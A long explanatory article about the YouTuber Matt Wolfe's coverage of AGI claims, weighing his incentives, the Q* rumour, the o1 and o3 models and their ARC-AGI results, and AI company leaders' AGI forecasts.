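# Matt Wolfe on AGI claims and the hype around new AI models

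## Who Matt Wolfe is and how an AGI claim can be checked

Matt Wolfe is an American YouTuber and entrepreneur who covers AI tools and news for a general audience. He runs the website and newsletter Future Tools and co-hosts the podcast The Next Wave. Much of his work consists of reacting to new AI products, and he has also reacted to claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. Some of these claims are about a model that anyone can try, but trying today's model won't settle claims about what AI will do years from now.

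### From a spreadsheet to a media business

Wolfe came to AI from online marketing. HubSpot, the software company behind his podcast, describes him as a former WordPress site builder and an affiliate marketer, who earns a commission on products he recommends. Defiance Media's *Exploring the AI World with Matt Wolfe* (2023) dates his first technology content to 2009 and his turn to AI to mid-2020. Video Highlight's *I Make $750K/Month With an AI YouTube Channel*, a machine-generated summary of a later podcast interview, puts the turn in 2021. Either way, he was already covering AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to that summary, his channel, which had only two or three thousand subscribers until 2021, then gained about 100,000 a month for several months.

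In late 2022 Wolfe was logging every AI tool he tried in a personal spreadsheet. According to Future Tools' own history, the spreadsheet became a public directory, but people later stopped browsing directories and began asking AI assistants which tools to use. The company now focuses more on news, a short list of recommendations and the newsletter, which goes out on Wednesdays and Fridays to more than 250,000 readers by its own count. The YouTube channel is larger, with 977,000 subscribers and 75.6 million views across 740 videos around July 2026, according to *Matt Wolfe YouTube channel analysis* by the analytics site OutlierKit.

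HubSpot's *Meet Your New Chief AI Officer* announced Wolfe and the entrepreneur Nathan Lands as the first hosts of its podcast *The Next Wave*. Maria Gharib, head writer of the AI newsletter Mindstream, joined Wolfe for news episodes in October 2025 and was co-hosting with him by February 2026. In one of the October episodes, Wolfe said he had slowed down on the news roundups for his own channel and that the podcast could partly replace them. Relying on the podcast makes his views harder to identify, because HubSpot's transcript runs the speakers together without names.

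Wolfe's descriptions of his job have changed considerably. In the first Future Tools newsletter, *The First Ever!*, sent in January 2023, he promised to "completely blow your mind every week". It offered five tools, three news stories and a scheme for selling AI-drawn colouring books. The 2026 site opens with the claim that thousands of tools launch every month and "almost none of them matter".

There is little evidence that Wolfe has gone from enthusiast to sceptic. In the 2023 issue, Wolfe was already unsure whether AI narration was exciting and expected "mountains of junk content". The current sign-up page, *Keep up with AI in five minutes, twice a week*, still offers new subscribers a database of more than 38 "proven" ways to make side money with AI. Neither slogan states a view about AGI, and the clearer change is in the product. It went from a directory, which is more valuable when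 there are lots of tools to list, to a filter, which is more valuable when readers believe that most tools waste their time.

### Which words are his

Smooth Media, an agency that represents online creators, says in *Two years of building the future* that it reworked the newsletter's format with Wolfe, moved it to two issues a week and built a sponsorship strategy. The agency doesn't say who drafts the issues. It employs a newsletter editor, but nothing it has published shows that she works on Future Tools. Wolfe (2026) is the only author named in the newsletter's archive.

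It is therefore uncertain who wrote the recent issues, and one can safely say only that they were published under Wolfe's name. The first issue is better evidence of his views. Wolfe signed it, wrote it in the first person and added a postscript promising that a human had written all of it. The text in the tool directory is much weaker evidence. Future Tools says in its FAQ that a GPT-3.5 program writes the tool summaries from each company's homepage and a human checks them before publication. Wolfe also has ChatGPT or Claude fill out the details of stories on a separate news blog. His own speech on video or podcasts is the best evidence of what he thinks about a model.

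### What the money rewards

Wolfe earns his living from an audience interested in AI, largely through companies that pay to reach it. According to the Video Highlight summary, sponsorship makes up about 60% of his revenue, and his best month brought in around $750,000, mostly through long-term brand-ambassador deals. The summary is machine-written and misspells his surname, so the percentage is rough, but the podcast's own description also gives the $750,000 figure. The summary also lists angel investments in AI companies, including the image generator Leonardo AI and the coding platforms Replit and Factory.

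The worry is that each of these arrangements pays better when the coverage is favorable. A sponsor selling AI software wants viewers who are excited about AI, and under a long-term deal, a harsh verdict puts months of future income at risk. An affiliate link earns nothing if the reviewer advises against the product. Investors gain when other people come to believe in the company. Access creates a similar incentive without any payment. Future Tools displays photographs of Wolfe interviewing Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and an executive who expects a tough interview can turn down the next invitation. A company that expects a harsh review can likewise refuse to give the reviewer early access to a product.

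"50+ INSANE Ways To Use Nano Banana (For FREE)", about a Google image model, tops OutlierKit's list of Wolfe's breakout videos. It drew 423,000 views, 4.6 times his recent median. One video can't show that the capital letters attracted the views, but a creator who saw that result would have little reason to try a more sober title.

Future Tools answers this with its stated policy that "sponsors are labeled" and "affiliate links never change a ranking". More than 75% of the tools that companies submit are never listed, and people rather than software make the final choice. But Future Tools also sells slots on its advertising page that pin a tool to the top of the directory for a week, with at most two pinned at a time. These slots are labeled, so the policy holds if "ranking" means the editorial list.

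This is a decent answer to the charge of hidden payment, but it doesn't address how sponsorship might affect the choice of topics. In *Creator journalism at its finest*, Smooth Media praised a paid Adobe segment in one of Wolfe's news breakdowns with the words "Adobe had AI news, Matt had a video perfect for covering it". Viewers can learn from a label that Adobe paid, but not whether its news would have been included otherwise or which story got less time. On Hustle & Flowchart (2024), a business podcast, Wolfe talked about the strain of meeting old sponsorship agreements while publishing steadily.

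The policy doesn't cover titles and thumbnails either. On the Ray Edwards Show (2023), a marketing podcast, Wolfe argued that content a creator cares about is worth more than data-driven strategy or pleasing the algorithm. Yet according to the Video Highlight summary, he picks thumbnails by split test, showing different versions to different viewers, and borrows title ideas from successful channels in other fields. His investments are also missing from the site's statement of principles. The programmer and AI blogger Simon Willison goes further, listing his sources of income on his own site and taking no payment for writing about specific topics.

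None of this shows that Wolfe has slanted a verdict, and some evidence suggests he hasn't. In the October 2025 podcast he said that OpenAI, the best-known company in his field, was losing billions of dollars a year and badly needed new ways to make money. He suggested it might one day take payment to steer shoppers towards particular brands. But HubSpot's own advertisement ran in the same episode, so his criticism of OpenAI doesn't show how freely he would speak about a sponsor. A consultant sizing him up as a competitor, in State of AI's *Adjacent Voice*, called his titles "clickbait-adjacent" but credited him with saying when a tool is overhyped. The profile gives no instance of this, so it is weak evidence. Wolfe's incentives are a reason to check what he said against what happened.

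### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter, its 2018 mission statement, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, it doesn't matter how the system does the work, and abilities that nobody pays for don't count. Applying it still requires deciding how much supervision is compatible with "highly autonomous", whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones, and whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. Rumman Chowdhury, who researches responsible AI, discussed the problems with such definitions on the radio programme Science Friday.

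*A Definition of AGI*, a paper by researchers from some thirty institutions, uses a different standard, the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. Its framework comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results. The researchers test an AI system in ten cognitive domains and combine the results into one score from 0 to 100%. According to Audible's *A Definition of AGI*, a podcast description of the paper, GPT-4 scored 27% and the next generation 58%. The profile was "jagged", with superhuman performance in some areas and severe deficits in others.

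A model can be AGI under one of these definitions and not the other. Suppose a company releases an AI agent that does most paid work better than the people now doing it, but can't retain anything it learned the day before. It works around this by writing notes to a file and rereading them every morning. Under OpenAI's definition this agent is AGI, since an employer pays for the finished work and has no reason to care about the file. Under the cognitive standard it isn't, because an educated adult can form lasting memories and the agent can't. The company and a critic could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

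Conversely, a model might do very well on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions used to compare models) and still be bad at running a shop. Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, lists this gap between clean tests and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He describes attempts to measure it, including simulated vending-machine businesses and a real café where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. So strong benchmark results alone are weak evidence that a model meets OpenAI's definition.

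Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems instead of asking whether or not they are AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists their six levels as "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". The researchers also separate narrow systems from general ones. Grades are more informative than a yes or no, but companies can exploit them in marketing. A company could truthfully describe a modest general-purpose chatbot as "Emerging AGI", and a headline writer could drop "Emerging". There is still no agreed test for whether a system qualifies as AGI.

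No definition of AGI in Wolfe's own words has been found, even in the host's notes on an interview by the YouTuber Dylan Curious that has "AGI" in its title. Readers therefore have to infer from context what standard Wolfe has in mind when he uses the term, and sometimes the context isn't enough to tell.

### Capability claims, forecasts and calls

A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do now. In the October 2025 podcast, Wolfe made a simple one about ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser. He had asked it to find an article about AI agents that he had read a few days earlier on the news site TechCrunch, and it offered three candidates, including the right one. Anyone with the browser could repeat the test immediately. If it failed half the time, that would show that Wolfe's single success was luck.

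A forecast is a statement about what AI will do by some future time, so testing today cannot confirm it. In the same conversation, Wolfe said he thought OpenAI wanted people to stop using browsers and just tell their phone what to buy. This is partly a guess about the company's intentions and partly a forecast, and because it has no date, it can never be conclusively proven wrong.

A call is a statement worth comparing with later events. It has to be Wolfe's own, carry the date he made it, and describe an outcome that somebody else could recognise. A forecast also needs a deadline. In the first newsletter, Wolfe believed the world was "not too far off" from sparing narrators long hours in a recording booth, but that isn't a call because it has no deadline. "AGI by 2028" has a deadline, but it comes from the title of a November 2025 Next Wave episode, and the title doesn't show who made the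 prediction or whether Wolfe agreed.

In the Dylan Curious interview, the host paraphrases two more of Wolfe's predictions. Wolfe thought AI would likely be able to make Hollywood-quality films by 2030. This is close to checkable, because there will be films to judge in 2030, though people will disagree about what counts as "Hollywood-quality". He also gave a 75–80% chance that his children would live to 200. This prediction sounds more precise because it includes a number, but nobody listening to the interview will live long enough to check it.

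The date of a statement about AGI matters as much as the deadline it gives, because opinion about AGI moves in hype cycles, with expectations rising and then falling back. Wiblin describes how short forecasts for AGI became widespread in the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. In the second half of the year, forecasts grew longer than they had been before those models appeared. An undated "AGI is close" is therefore hard to interpret, since the claim matched prevailing opinion in early 2025 but went against it by that autumn.

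## The Q* rumour and the o1 and o3 models

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. Around then, Reuters and the technology news site The Information reported that a possible cause of the firing was a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which almost nobody outside the company had heard of.

Reuters relied on two anonymous sources and hadn't seen the letter they described. Hetzner (2023) summarised their account for Fortune in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*. According to the sources, several staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Q* had reportedly solved grade-school mathematics problems, and the letter revived an argument over whether Altman was commercialising the technology too fast.

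A neural network that can do grade-school mathematics could be alarming, even though pocket calculators have done sums for decades, because the two work differently. Hetzner explained that a calculator follows fixed instructions, while a neural network learns patterns from data and produces whatever seems plausible. If such a network could reach correct answers on its own, that would suggest some capacity for reasoning, and perhaps a step towards AGI.

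The Verge, another technology site, then published a contrary account from an anonymous source, who said that the board never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress played no part in the firing. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told employees what the media reports were about, without commenting on their accuracy. When The Verge asked Altman about Q* at the end of November, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak". People don't usually call a made-up story a leak, so his wording is decent evidence that the project existed, but it isn't evidence that anyone wrote a letter about it or that the letter got Altman fired.

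### Wolfe's explanation of the firing

Wolfe's first theory was nearly the opposite of his later one. On 17 November, about twenty minutes after hearing the news, he recorded an unplanned video in which he praised Altman for discussing the dangers of AI as well as the benefits. He wondered whether the board objected to this and wanted somebody who would only talk about the positives.

In the 22 November issue of his Future Tools newsletter, Wolfe described a commercial arm, led by Altman, that wanted to raise money and bring AI products to the masses, and a more cautious non-profit board that wanted to focus on safe and responsible research. He believed everyone involved had meant well, but he was annoyed that the board still hadn't explained itself properly. He called his own running posts about the affair "armchair detective rumorings", and he didn't mention Q* in the issue.

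Wolfe had also posted on 20 November that a press account matched the story in his latest video. It's unclear which account he meant, but it can't have been the Q* reports, which came out later.

The Q* rumour doesn't seem to have changed Wolfe's mind. In his news video a few days later, he presented the connection between Q* and the firing as speculation and didn't adopt it, even though a cautious board alarmed by a powerful new model would have fitted his theory very well.

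The theory turned out to be partly right at best. On the day of the firing, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, a complaint about honesty that could have arisen at a company with no safety mission. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes conflicts, accusations and shifting alliances among the people involved. Wolfe had seen reports of some of this. His newsletter listed reported tension between Altman and the board member Helen Toner, and a report that Altman had wanted another director, Adam D'Angelo, to step down. But he treated these as rumours from X and based his explanation on the two philosophies.

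### "Sort of hearsay"

The best record of what Wolfe thought about Q* is a bilingual transcript of his weekly news video, *【マット・ウルフのAIニュース】英語解説を日本語で読む* (2023), posted on the Japanese site note.com and dated 25 November. He told viewers he hadn't made a full video about Q* because so little was verified. All the sources were anonymous, and he compared the chain of evidence to "a friend of a friend told their mom", but he considered Reuters and The Information credible. He then read out The Verge's contrary account, which made the story less exciting, and said he wanted "something a little more concrete".

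This was a good judgement, and it held up. The reports combined claims about a project, a letter and a motive for the firing. Altman's later remark about a leak supported the claim about the project, but anonymous sources still contradicted each other about the letter.

Wolfe made one mistake in weighing the evidence. He told viewers that there was "a denial from OpenAI", but in the passage he had just read aloud, OpenAI's spokesperson denied only that Murati had confirmed the reports. The flat denial of the letter came from an unnamed person, the same kind of source he had been warning viewers about.

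He was much less careful about what Q* might lead to. He noted that language models were bad at mathematics, but that Q* could apparently do some and learn to do more. Encryption uses mathematics to protect passwords and bank details, so he reasoned that a system that kept improving might eventually break it and cause "widespread chaos". He called this a gross oversimplification, but also called the implications "huge and very scary".

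The inference from doing mathematics to breaking codes is weak. Much of the encryption on the web depends on problems such as finding the prime factors of a number hundreds of digits long, and no mathematician knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. A model could therefore master all the mathematics in textbooks and still be unable to break this encryption. It would have to discover a new method, and a system that had just passed a grade-school test was very far from being able to do that.

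AI has since gone far beyond grade-school mathematics. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem.

Wolfe was right that encryption depends on mathematics. But he gave no date and said only that Q* "could" do these things, so the warning is too vague to count as a successful forecast.

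He also promised to return to Q* once there was confirmation. No newsletter in the Future Tools archive between then and mid-December has Q* in its title, although a secret project that might threaten humanity would have made an excellent headline. The titles are about AI assistants, AI video, building apps and Google's Gemini. The issues may still mention Q* in their text.

Wolfe was cautious about the evidence, but his language was dramatic. He opened the video by saying that he had stopped calling every week "insane" because the word had lost its meaning, but that this week really was. He closed by saying that the world would "never be the same", and gave the possibility of Q* as one of his reasons. He also assured viewers that the title wasn't clickbait, though he admitted that he didn't yet know what it would be. A viewer who remembered only the opening and the ending would have had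 a much stronger impression of Q* than his assessment supported.

### From Q* to o1

Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on reasoning technology called "Strawberry", formerly known as Q*. OpenAI released o1 on 12 September, and Metz (2024) wrote in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* that the company called it Strawberry internally. The podcast Everyday AI mentioned both Q* and Strawberry as earlier names when it covered the launch.

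The connection between Strawberry and o1 is fairly solid, but the connection back to Q* is weaker because it depends mostly on the July report, which the podcast may only have been repeating. An analyst at the research firm Forrester suggested that the name Q* came from Q-learning, a method in which a system learns how much reward to expect from each action it could take. In Q-learning, Q* is the standard symbol for the value of an action when every later choice is the best possible. The guess is reasonable, but the name isn't enough to infer how OpenAI trained the model.

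An ordinary chatbot starts writing its answer immediately, one word or piece of a word at a time, and on a hard problem it may commit to a mistake in the first line. According to OpenAI's *Belajar untuk menalar dengan LLM* (2024), the Indonesian edition of its launch post, the company used reinforcement learning to train o1 to produce a long internal chain of thought before it responds. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. The model can then try an approach, find that it fails and try another before the user sees anything. People already got some of this benefit by asking older chatbots to think step by step, but o1 was trained to do it. The extra steps take time and money. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) describes major trade-offs in cost and performance, and notes that some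 of the reasoning is hidden from the user. Because a model of this kind can often score higher by working longer on each question, its benchmark scores mean little without information about how much they cost to achieve.

The results were far beyond grade-school mathematics. OpenAI reported that o1 reached the 89th percentile in competitive programming and placed among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the Mathematical Olympiad. It was also more accurate than people with PhDs on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in physics, biology and chemistry. These were OpenAI's own measurements, but anyone with access could try the preview version from that day.

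No statement has turned up, in the Next Wave episode of 21 January 2025 or elsewhere, about what Wolfe expected of o1, how he tested it or what he concluded, so there is no prediction or verdict to assess. A quick verdict would have been risky. To the Forrester analyst, o1 seemed like an incremental update on first use, and the analyst decided it was a significant step forward only after exploring it more. A YouTuber who films and publishes a review on launch day can give only a first impression, and has to return to the model later to see whether it holds up.

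### o3 and the price of a puzzle

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three months after o1. The headline of Goldman's (2024) Fortune story, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, continued with the question "Is this AGI?"

Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI, a benchmark designed by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people can solve many of the puzzles without training, and memorised facts help little because the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle.

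In Chollet's announcement, which Willison quoted on his blog, o3 scored 75.7% on a set of puzzles that the organisers don't publish. With about 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles, which the rules allow, so some of the jump may reflect practice with the format. It would be hard to explain most of the jump that way, because by OpenAI's figures o3 also improved on tests that have nothing to do with grids. For example, it solved 72% of a set of real software problems, when the best score at the start of that month had been 55%.

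But Chollet didn't think o3 was AGI. The model still failed some puzzles that people find very easy, and he expected it to score much lower on a harder version of the benchmark.

The cost was another reason for caution. Running o3 in its cheaper configuration on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 each. If cost rises in proportion to compute, the expensive configuration cost about $2,900 each. If the unpublished puzzles cost the same as the public ones, OpenAI would have spent about $285,000 more per hundred puzzles to solve roughly twelve more, or around $24,000 for each additional solution. Chollet estimated that a person could do a puzzle for about $5. The high score is still evidence of what the technique could do, especially as computing gets cheaper, but it's poor evidence that o3 was ready to replace anyone, which is what matters under OpenAI's economic definition of AGI.

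Customers also never got the model that produced those scores. OpenAI told ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested in December. ARC Prize measured the released model at 41% on the low reasoning setting and 53% on the medium one, still about ten times GPT-4o's score and at a much lower price than in December. But a reviewer who had told viewers in December that they would soon get a model that scored 87.5% would have been wrong.

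It is unknown whether Wolfe said anything like that, because neither his first reaction to the December scores nor his own words from the Next Wave episode of 22 April 2025 have been found.

### DeepSeek, and the launches he tested

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and reported results close to o1's. American technology shares fell sharply a week later. The Next Wave episode of 4 February directly raised the question of whether the hype was deserved, but Wolfe's own answer hasn't been found either.

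His method is easier to examine in the November 2023 video, because after discussing Q* he covered several launches and tried some of the products on camera. The best test was of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which had gained the ability to answer questions about YouTube videos. Wolfe gave it an hour-long lecture on language models and asked for the main topics. Bard displayed an error message but then gave a plausible list. Wolfe pointed out that he couldn't tell whether the list came from the video or from the timestamps in the lecturer's description. He was right to raise this, because a correct answer is evidence that a model can watch a video only if the model couldn't have got the answer more easily some other way. He fairly concluded that the feature left something to be desired, but he could have settled the question by choosing a video without timestamps.

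Stability AI's video generator, Stable Video Diffusion, came with a chart showing that viewers preferred its clips to Runway's and Pika's. Wolfe said he didn't totally understand the chart, guessed correctly that it came from asking people which clips they liked, and made three clips of his own. In the first, smoke billowed around a rocket that didn't move. A lake scene came out "pretty solid". A picture of a wolf took eight minutes to process and warped into nothing. He thought the quality was about the same as the competition's, perhaps slightly better, and said it didn't feel like a huge leap.

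Three clips are a small sample, and he didn't give the same pictures to the other generators. Still, his verdict holds up on the evidence he had. It was specific enough for anyone to check that week, and it's compatible with Stability AI's chart, since a model can win most of the votes by being slightly better each time. He also said he was "pretty blown away" by Runway's new motion brush, which animates only the parts of a picture that the user paints over. It moved the clouds in a landscape and changed the reflections in the water to match. When he tried it on some butterflies, he told viewers that they seemed to be falling rather than flapping their wings.

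Wolfe was less consistent about models he hadn't tried. When Inflection AI claimed that its new model was second only to GPT-4, he noticed that GPT-4 was missing from the company's chart. But he accepted Microsoft's benchmark results for Orca 2, a pair of small models said to match or beat much larger ones, without asking what the benchmarks measured. He repeated the claim that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 made things up half as often, and told viewers that it would "hallucinate a heck of a lot less". But then he reported someone else's test, which found that Claude's recall of a fact depended on where the fact appeared in a long document, and warned that the model wasn't guaranteed to retrieve it.

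The same video contains one forecast with a deadline. Elon Musk had said that his company's chatbot, Grok, would reach subscribers to X's most expensive plan the following week, and Wolfe told viewers that they "should be getting access" during the week of 27 November. The rollout began on about 7 December, a few days later than forecast. Wolfe had repeated Musk's claim with none of the doubt he had expressed about the anonymous sources on Q*.

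## AI company leaders' statements that AGI is near

Reviewers cannot test an AI company leader's claim that AGI is close by trying a product. Sam Altman made the best-known claims of this kind in 2025, but no reply by Wolfe to any of them has turned up. Evidence of how Wolfe handled such claims comes mostly from a summary of one video and his podcast's episode notes.

### Altman in 2025, and the podcast's predictions

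According to MasoCampus' *AI News* (2024), a one-paragraph blog post, the November 2024 video covered the idea that OpenAI would release AGI in 2025, and how Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defined the term. It also covered critics who thought progress was slowing because companies were running short of training data. The video's response was that models were improving in other ways, by using tools and by making better use of computing power while answering.

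The post doesn't separate Wolfe's opinions from the news he was reporting, but if the answer to the critics was his own, it was a good one. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, says many people thought progress had stalled in the same period, just as the training of reasoning models was taking off. The video's title, "AI Takes Control in January!", apparently refers to an OpenAI agent that could operate a computer. OpenAI did release one on 23 January 2025, but it worked only in a web browser and only for subscribers to the most expensive plan, and AGI didn't arrive that year.

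In early January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". Outsiders couldn't check this, because OpenAI published neither the method nor a completion date. His belief that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year was easier to check. He also wrote that OpenAI was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task.

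The Next Wave released *AI Predictions That Will Completely Change Life In 2025* (2025) on 7 January. The first entry in the episode's notes is "Basic AGI emerging by 2025, transforming tasks". The notes for the following episode, about a trade show, include "Hopes for AGI, aiming next for ASI" (artificial superintelligence). This is close enough to Altman's post that the hosts may have been discussing it. But the notes don't identify the speaker, and the words could just as easily have come from Wolfe's co-host, Nathan Lands.

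Some of the January predictions can now be checked, regardless of who made them. The prediction of "basic AGI" failed under both definitions discussed earlier, though this is arguable because the notes don't define "basic."

The prediction that AI video would reach "new realism by 2025" was more accurate. 80,000 Hours compares a picture of an otter using wifi on a plane, made by the image generator Midjourney in 2022, with a video of otters on planes that a researcher got from his first prompt in 2025. One hand-picked example is weak evidence about the average clip, but AI-generated visuals have clearly become more realistic.

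The hosts also discussed whether the new reasoning models might solve "frontier math problems". This may refer to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, on which OpenAI had just reported 25% for o3. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached the top of the scale on an even harder set of problems. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours writer had forecast only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The hosts' optimism proved more accurate than this specialist's forecast, although the forecast was easier to prove wrong because it gave a figure and a date.

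Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, reported that rumours of a secret AGI at OpenAI had gone viral on X. Two weeks after his blog post, Altman replied that the company hadn't built AGI and wouldn't deploy it the following month, and told people to cut their expectations a hundredfold. This is consistent with the blog post, since a company can know how to build something without having built it, but it shows that the post contained little information about timing.

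By June Altman was bolder again, writing in an essay called *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". A takeoff is a period in which AI improves faster and faster, usually because AI systems are helping to build their successors. Altman admitted that AI wasn't yet rewriting itself without human help and called what was happening a "larval version" of that process. He predicted that systems that could "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that could do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The first prediction was right. According to 80,000 Hours, in October 2026 AI solved hundreds of the most important problems in mathematics, many of which had been open for decades.

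In January 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* reported that three forecasts for 2025 had not come true. Elon Musk had expected chatbots to become smarter than humans, Altman had expected fully autonomous AI workers, and Amodei had expected AI to be writing 90% of all software code.

### "AGI by 2028"

The title of the Next Wave episode of 4 November 2025 most likely also refers to Altman. A week earlier, he had announced that OpenAI's internal goal was to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, though he said the company might totally fail at this.

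If this was the source, the title made a goal sound like a forecast and replaced an automated AI researcher with AGI. A system could design excellent experiments on neural networks and still be hopeless at negotiating a lease or calming an angry customer, in which case it wouldn't be AGI because it couldn't do most economically valuable work. Someone who expects AGI soon after an automated researcher needs a further argument, usually that the researcher would quickly invent whatever is missing.

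The term AGI also had legal consequences that week, because OpenAI had just renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft, including what happens when OpenAI reaches AGI and who decides that it has. Under the new terms, a panel of experts would have to verify the claim, which is where The Vergecast's *God will be declared by a panel of experts* gets its title. Altman therefore couldn't settle the matter for Microsoft by saying in an interview that AGI had arrived.

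No prediction by Wolfe of when AGI will arrive was found, including from his August 2025 discussion with the YouTubers Wes Roth and Dylan Curious. No account of the worries he expressed in that discussion was found either.

### The interviews with Hassabis and Suleyman

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has been more consistent about dates than his rivals. The forum post *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast* summarizes an interview in which he said that DeepMind, founded in 2010, was conceived as a 20-year project and was on track, and that he wouldn't be surprised to see AGI within a decade. 80,000 Hours reports that his estimate later went from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to "probably 3–5 years ..." in January 2025.

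That was a big change in a few months, but Hassabis's predicted date has hardly moved since. His January 2025 forecast of three to five years meant 2028 to 2030. In May 2025, Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) reported that he and Google co-founder Sergey Brin both expected AGI around 2030. A year later, he told Axios that it could be four years away or less (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026), which again means 2030 or a bit sooner. Over this period, the time remaining in his forecast shrank about as fast as time passed, whereas a common complaint about AGI forecasts is that AGI always stays the same number of years away.

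Wolfe's interview with him came out in July 2025, two months after the joint appearance with Brin. HubSpot's notes for the episode list drug discovery, training methods, robotics, AI agents, the risks to society and Google's efforts to win public trust, but not AGI. Wolfe may still have asked about it, since such notes leave a lot out, but HubSpot evidently thought other topics would attract listeners.

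Hassabis had already said in public when he expected AGI, so asking him only for a date would have added little. More useful questions would have been what an AI system would have to do before he called it AGI, and what result in the next year would make him push the date back. No record has turned up of Wolfe asking such questions of Hassabis or of Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, or of what Wolfe concluded about AGI from either conversation.

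### Did nearly everyone agree about extinction?

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published in May 2023. It called for governments and others to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The pioneering researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. Wolfe wrote that month that nearly all notable figures in AI agreed with the statement.

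This was an exaggeration. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. In response to the statement, he said superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist yet. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, said the existential risks he thought of were pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that AI would be part of the solution. In June 2023 LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in a public debate that AI posed no existential threat.

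Wolfe could have said correctly that an impressive number of notable figures had signed. The signatures don't support "nearly all", because the list leaves out people who refused and so can't show what share of the field agrees. Hassabis himself described disagreement in the interview in the forum notes. He said that some very famous people saw no risks while others, such as Hinton, saw a lot, and he placed himself in the middle.

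### Fundraising or inside knowledge

Sceptics of the leaders' forecasts point out that AI companies need huge amounts of money. Investors will pay more for a company that might soon do most of the world's work, so its chief executive benefits from saying that it will, whether or not it's true. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that such people "almost 'have' to say these things" for their investors, and asked why anyone would listen to them when nobody takes tobacco executives' word about tobacco.

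Hassabis accepts part of this. In January 2025 he told the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he didn't expect any company to reach AGI that year, and he criticised people who hyped the technology for business goals (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). Google can pay for AI research out of its profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside investors, and Altman and Amodei have tended to sound more urgent than Hassabis. One would expect this pattern if the need to raise money led executives to predict AGI sooner, but three people are too few to prove it, and Hassabis also has a product to sell. He gave his line about the "foothills of the singularity" at the end of Google's 2026 developer conference, after more than two hours of announcements. He told Semafor that he had wanted to be "authentic" about his thinking (*Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts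 we're at the foothills of the singularity*).

The opposing argument is that leaders are reporting what they see. They use models months before the public does, they know which experiments worked, and they can compare the current rate of progress with last year's. People with less financial interest in AI have also changed their minds after using the products. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* cites the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Even LeCun now expects AGI in "several years", according to 80,000 Hours, though he has since started his own AI company.

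Both arguments can be right. A motive to exaggerate makes a statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the statement false. From inside their companies, chief executives can see what the next model can do, and perhaps the one after that. They know far less about 2030, which depends on whether the methods keep working and whether the money lasts. The 80,000 Hours writer takes a similar middle position, calling the chief executives too optimistic but putting the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

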